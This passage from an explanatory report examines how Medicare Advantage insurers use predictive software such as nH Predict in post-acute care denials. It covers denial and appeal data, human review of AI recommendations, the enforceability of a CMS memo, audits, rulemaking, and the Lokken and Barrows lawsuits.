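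Among the three largest insurers, UnitedHealth had lower denial rates in June 2024 than in the Senate data for 2022, while CVS and Humana had higher ones. MedCity News (2026) reports that in June 2024 UnitedHealth denied 71 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. The corresponding rates were 80 and 51 percent at CVS and 72 and 54 percent at Humana. The comparison is weak because it sets one month against a full year and the two investigations collected their data separately. Still, there is no sign of a general fall in denials.

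NaviHealth processed half of all the nursing facility requests and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. NH Predict may not be the reason for naviHealth's higher denial rate, because naviHealth's patients and client insurers may differ from the others'. The inspector general raised concerns about contractors' training and oversight, not their software.

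When patients or providers appealed a nursing facility denial, insurers reversed it 95 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the time when naviHealth had issued it. Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers denied about 120. Patients or providers appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 98 or so denials were wrong, because nobody appealed them.

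People probably appeal when they have a strong case or a determined family or facility helping them, so the denials that were not appealed may well have been sounder on average. They may also include many wrongful denials of people too ill to appeal. A reversal does not always prove that the first decision was wrong given the information the insurer had at the time. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) notes that the first request may have lacked documents. In its analysis of the inspector general's reports, KFF adds that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial early, because a denial it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public star rating.

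The two measures differed widely in 2019. Insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials across all services that year. The inspector general found that 13 percent of denials were wrong in a sample drawn from all of that year's denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them.

Software could widen this gap. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal and act on them earlier. An insurer that took more care only with those cases would lose fewer appeals without helping people who never appeal.

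A better measure may come from the HHS inspector general. The office's plan for the series, *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), includes reviewing medical records for a sample of cases to see how many denied admissions met Medicare's rules. One project in the series is still active.

Data for all services don't show a drop in denials either. According to KFF, insurers denied 6.4 percent of prior authorization requests in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024, the first year of the new coverage rules. The increase doesn't show that the rules failed, because an insurer's denial rate also rises when it stops requiring approval for services it nearly always approved, which leaves no patient worse off. UnitedHealth, which had cut the number of services that need approval, had one of the lowest numbers of requests per member in 2024 and the highest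 denial rate, 12.8 percent. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by type of service and expects to require them from all plans in 2027.

None of these figures covers the memo's main example, in which an insurer ends a stay it has already approved. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for data on such terminations, with replies due by July 28, 2026. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, lists requests for the number of termination notices since 2023, the average stay before a notice, and how often patients who won an appeal then received another notice. These records, combined with each patient's predicted discharge date, would come close to showing whether insurers end care based on predictions. The senators did not ask for those dates, but they asked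 what the companies had done since October 2025 to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

The memo's approach works only if the people who review cases are willing and able to disagree with the software. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, call the alternative a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry that when AI gathers the evidence and writes the summary, reviewers start with a preconceived idea of the right answer. They also cite reports that insurers, to cut costs, press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely.

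Their policy brief, based on an article in *Health Affairs*, draws on research into how insurers and providers use AI, a survey of what vendors sell, and the team's ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals. It does not measure how often insurers' reviewers overrule their software, and the team says there is little concrete evidence on how these tools are used or how well they work. Some Stanford staff who prepared coverage requests understood very little about how generative AI works. The team suspects that claims staff at insurers, who often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure, may also struggle to spot errors.

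The brief also reports a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators. Of the large health insurers surveyed in 16 states, 84 percent used AI for some operational purpose and 37 percent used it for prior authorization. Fewer than a quarter told providers when they had used it. The survey covered health insurers in general and relied on their own answers, so it shows that the tools are common but not how they affect Medicare Advantage decisions. Mello is unsympathetic to insurers that call the criticism unfair, saying in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* that they "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims" that AI benefits their members.

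Mello and colleagues would go further than the memo. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-written summary or recommendation to deny. The reviewer would then judge the condition of the woman with the broken hip before seeing the prediction of 17 days. This would handle the hard case much better than a ban on relying on the prediction "alone". Reviewers would lose some of the time that software saves, which Mello and colleagues accept, and they might miss relevant evidence that a good tool would have found.

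CMS is now testing AI for similar reviews in Traditional Medicare through its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began on January 1, 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. According to KFF, the model adds prior authorization for selected services, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, and tests the use of AI in reviewing the requests. The memo does not apply to WISeR because it interprets rules for private insurers. The task is also simpler than deciding when a nursing home stay should end, because the reviewer checks one request against set criteria and does not have to predict a length of stay. But a reviewer who sees the software recommend a refusal could defer to it just as easily as one who works for an insurer.

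## Whether the memo can be enforced

CMS can penalize an insurer for breaking the 2023 rule, but probably not for breaking the memo alone. CMS put the rule through public notice and comment, the procedure for making binding regulations. It issued the memo without that procedure, as sub-regulatory guidance, which explains an agency's existing rules. This makes little difference for most of what CMS wrote about software, because the rule already contains the duty, but it matters where the memo goes further than the rule.

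### What the memo adds to the regulation

Most federal agencies may publish interpretations of their rules without asking for public comment. Under the Medicare Act, however, a policy that "establishes or changes a substantive legal standard" on the scope of benefits, payment or eligibility can take effect only as a regulation.

The Supreme Court applied that provision in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019). The health department had posted figures on a website that lowered payments to hospitals with many low-income patients, and argued that it was only interpreting existing law. The Court ruled 7–1 that the department should have given notice and taken comments. It did not settle what counts as a substantive legal standard, so it is unclear whether a limit on insurers' software would be one. An insurer could argue that such a limit affects which care it has to cover. CMS could answer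 that the limit only governs how the insurer decides, without changing the benefits.

CMS might also ask a court to defer to its reading of its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie*, decided in June 2019, the Supreme Court kept that kind of deference but narrowed it. The regulation must still be genuinely ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary way of interpreting it. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, official, and based on its expertise and considered judgment.

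The memo is an official statement on a subject within CMS's expertise, and CMS had already written much the same about algorithms in the preamble to the 2023 rule, so insurers could hardly claim surprise. The requirement that the regulation be ambiguous is harder to meet. Where paragraph (c) of section 422.101 is clear, CMS doesn't need deference, and where the regulation doesn't address a subject, there may be no ambiguous text to interpret.

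| Statement in the memo | Basis in the regulation | Room to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not use a larger data set instead of the patient's own record | Paragraph (c) requires the insurer to use the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes | Very little |
| Software may not apply unpublished criteria or shift criteria over time | Paragraphs (b) and (c) limit the grounds for denial and require publication | Very little |
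| The insurer must reassess the patient before sending a termination notice | Paragraph (c) requires an individual decision but does not mention reassessment | Some, mainly over what counts as reassessment |
| Software "should only" ensure fidelity with posted internal criteria | None; the regulation limits the reasons for a denial, not the uses of software | A lot |
| The insurer should check a tool for bias before using it | None in section 422.101; Section 1557 forbids discrimination itself | A lot, as to the advance check |

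CMS's position on the woman with the broken hip is therefore fairly secure. An insurer that ended her nursing home stay because a tool had predicted 17 days would be ignoring her history and notes, which would violate paragraph (c) even without the memo. An insurer that had read the nursing home's latest notes but not examined her could argue that the regulation requires nothing more. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give CMS's word "re-assessing".

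An insurer would have its strongest case against CMS if the agency tried to fine it for using software to forecast demand for beds, on the theory that tools may only check posted criteria. CMS is unlikely to do this, since it allowed length-of-stay predictions.

The health department adopted a firmer rule on bias three months after the memo. Section 92.210 of title 45, part of its May 2024 regulation under Section 1557, barred discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It also required covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Organizations had until May 1, 2025 to comply with those two duties, which would probably apply to a length-of-stay tool that uses the patient's age, as the plaintiffs say nH Predict does. Unlike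 the memo's sentence on bias, this was a regulation, and it covered tools already in use.

Guidance can carry weight without binding anyone. Under Medicare's appeal regulations, administrative law judges must give substantial deference to CMS guidance that applies to a case, although they may depart from it if they explain why. A patient whose appeal reaches a judge can therefore cite the memo. MA insurers also agree in their contracts with CMS to follow the agency's general instructions as well as its regulations. CMS could cite that clause against an insurer that ignored the memo, though the insurer would presumably reply that CMS can't use a contract to avoid the procedure *Allina* requires. If CMS withdrew the memo, patients would lose a clear explanation to cite, but insurers' duties under paragraph (c) would stay the same.

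### Audits and penalties

In its answer to question 14, CMS explained how it would enforce the new coverage rules. It planned routine program audits of some insurers in 2024 and added narrower audits of others that had none scheduled. The narrower audits covered the insurer's handling of coverage decisions and appeals, and its compliance program. Together, the audits were to include plans serving about 88 percent of people in Medicare Advantage, but that figure does not measure how many individual decisions CMS would review.

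CMS said that physicians working for it would review denied requests to see whether insurers had followed Medicare's coverage criteria. The auditors would also check that:

- internal criteria were public and met the evidence standard;
- professionals with suitable expertise had issued the refusals for lack of medical necessity;
- each insurer had set up the committee that must review its prior authorization policies every year.

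Algorithms are not on the list, although DLA Piper had expected CMS to look at them.

The omission matters less when a denial is plainly wrong. If the file shows that the patient met Medicare's criteria, CMS can act without knowing whether the refusal resulted from software, a badly trained nurse or a sales target. But a physician who reads only the patient's file can't tell that a reviewer copied a prediction, particularly if the patient had recovered by then. An auditor would need the tool's output and the times when staff opened and closed the file. CMS also wrote of reviewing "denied requests", which may not include decisions to end a stay that the insurer had already approved.

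CMS listed several penalties for insurers that break the rules, including notices of non-compliance, warning letters and mandatory corrective action plans. The more serious ones are fines and bans on marketing a plan or enrolling new members. CMS didn't say which violation would lead to which penalty. A ban on enrolment would probably worry a large insurer most, because its income depends on how many members it has.

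The inspector general's figures on post-acute denials come from June 2024, midway through the first audit year, so they are too early to show whether insurers changed their practices after the auditors reported.

### The attempt to put limits on AI into regulation

CMS could have removed most doubts about the memo's force by moving its contents into the regulation. It moved toward this on November 26, 2024, when it proposed rules for the 2026 plan year. CMS (2024) said they included "guardrails for the use of artificial intelligence" and clearer requirements for internal coverage criteria. The American Hospital Association said the guardrails were meant to prevent AI from causing inequitable treatment or access to care.

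The guardrails were narrower than the memo. According to Patil and Graham, in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, they would have prohibited plans from discriminating against members when using AI in prior authorization. That would have strengthened the weakest part of the memo, the sentence on bias, but it would not have specified how far a reviewer may rely on a predicted length of stay. The proposals on internal criteria, which included the ban on automatic denials that the Medicare Rights Center had supported, came closer to addressing that question.

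CMS issued the final rule on April 4, 2025, after the Trump administration had taken over. The agency left out the AI guardrails and the new provisions on internal criteria, but said it would continue to consider whether AI needed future rulemaking. Paragraph (c) stayed in force because declining to add a rule doesn't repeal an existing one, though an insurer might argue that CMS had decided not to regulate AI.

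CMS did adopt other parts of the proposal that help with enforcement. Patil and Graham report that CMS clarified that the appeal rules apply to any denial, whether the insurer decides before, during or after the care, and that members can always appeal a denial affecting treatment already under way. This gave regulatory backing to the memo's position that a so-called payment review is a coverage decision. The law firm Epstein Becker Green noted that the proposal would also turn some existing guidance into regulation. CMS did this for certain requirements, so it was evidently willing to make guidance binding in the same rule from which it dropped the AI proposal.

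CMS returned to the leftover proposals a year later. Its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (fact sheet, April 2, 2026) lists two policies on supplemental benefits and a technical point about quality ratings as carried over from the 2024 proposal.

The same rule removed a requirement that might have exposed biased software. Insurers' prior authorization committees no longer need a member with expertise in health equity or have to publish a yearly analysis of how prior authorization affects disadvantaged groups. Those analyses would have combined all services, so they might have missed a problem confined to nursing home stays, but they would have given outsiders some idea of whether insurers denied some groups of patients more often.

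On November 20, 2026, CMS proposed another large set of changes, mostly for 2028. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Parduhn, 2026) reported that changes to plans' quality ratings would cut payments to plans by more than $100 billion over a decade. The proposal's prior authorization provisions address electronic transactions, according to *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's scheduled publication on November 25, so none of it was in force in early December.

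### Patients' lawsuits

A patient whose coverage ends can appeal, and can go to court after exhausting the appeals. The Medicare Act doesn't offer an easy way to sue an insurer simply for breaking section 422.101. The two main class actions over nH Predict therefore rely on state law, and neither includes a claim for violating the memo.

The first, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also explains that the plaintiffs derived the "90% error rate" often attributed to the tool from the share of appealed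 denials that were reversed, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the predictions. UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

The plaintiffs had to overcome two obstacles. The first was that none of them had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which people normally must do before suing over benefits. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them from this requirement on February 13. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that no case got to court. If that was true, finishing the process was practically impossible, and some patients had become sicker or died in the meantime. The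 court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

The second obstacle was preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. Congress provided that Medicare Advantage standards supersede any state law or regulation on these plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. The Minnesota court asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a federal standard or frustrate its purpose. Five of the seven claims failed:

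- the claim of unjust enrichment, because the court would have had to decide which services UnitedHealth owed its members;
- the claim of insurance bad faith, because it would have had to judge whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable;
- three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes, because federal rules already govern how and when insurers decide.

Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about members' care. The court can rule on these claims by comparing that promise with what the company did, without applying Medicare's coverage rules.

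The detail in the 2023 rule makes it harder for patients to enforce similar requirements under state law, though CMS can enforce the rule itself. The court rejected the argument that state law could fill gaps in the federal standards partly because section 422.101 is so specific about what an insurer must consider. The court did not rely on the memo. It cited the regulation directly and defined a Medicare standard as a statutory provision or a published regulation, which would exclude a memo.

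The contract claims raise much the same question that CMS left open. If a nurse glances at a prediction and signs a termination notice, a jury may have to decide whether clinical staff made the decision, just as an auditor would have to decide whether the insurer relied on the prediction "alone". The contract claims also depend on one company's wording, so an insurer could weaken future claims by telling members that it uses software, without changing how it makes decisions.

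In the second case, *Barrows v. Humana*, the plaintiffs brought eight claims and conceded that federal law preempted three of them. On August 15, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky granted Humana's motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). The court followed the Minnesota ruling in holding that Medicare law does not preempt every common-law claim, so a court must look at each one separately.

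The two courts disagreed about what the patients were suing over. The Minnesota judge thought all the claims arose from a denial of benefits. The Kentucky judge found that most of the claims there concerned the process, since members said they had paid for an individual assessment by medical professionals and received one by AI. On that view, even a member who had never requested care could have a claim, and would not have to go through the appeals process first. The Kentucky court excused the plaintiffs from the appeals in any case. One of them, Sharon Merkley, alleged that Humana denied the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. Members of Congress had asked CMS in 2024 to set a minimum period between such denials.

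Humana argued that CMS already polices what insurers promise their members. The court replied that, on the plaintiffs' account, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no patient could finish the appeals process. The court's reply is not entirely convincing, because CMS can audit an insurer without waiting for an appeal, but it is stronger if the audits don't examine software.

The Minnesota case has since become a dispute over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted discovery to address first only whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The court refused on September 8, 2025, because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On March 9, 2026, it ordered the company to hand over documents on its AI claims process. ArentFox Schiff's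 *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls the set "expansive", but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, describes the plaintiffs' request as granted only in part. These records could show how often staff departed from the predictions, which CMS did not promise to check in its audits.

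The parties also dispute damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one measure is the amount members overpaid for plans that used nH Predict instead of the promised review. UnitedHealth sought to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised this defence more than a year too late and that they would need to investigate what it had disclosed to government agencies. They also cited an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect a practice that the insurer had kept from the regulator. Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 let UnitedHealth add the defence, so what the company told CMS about its software may now affect whether members can recover their premiums.

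Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, shows no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Her September order invited the parties to propose later deadlines.
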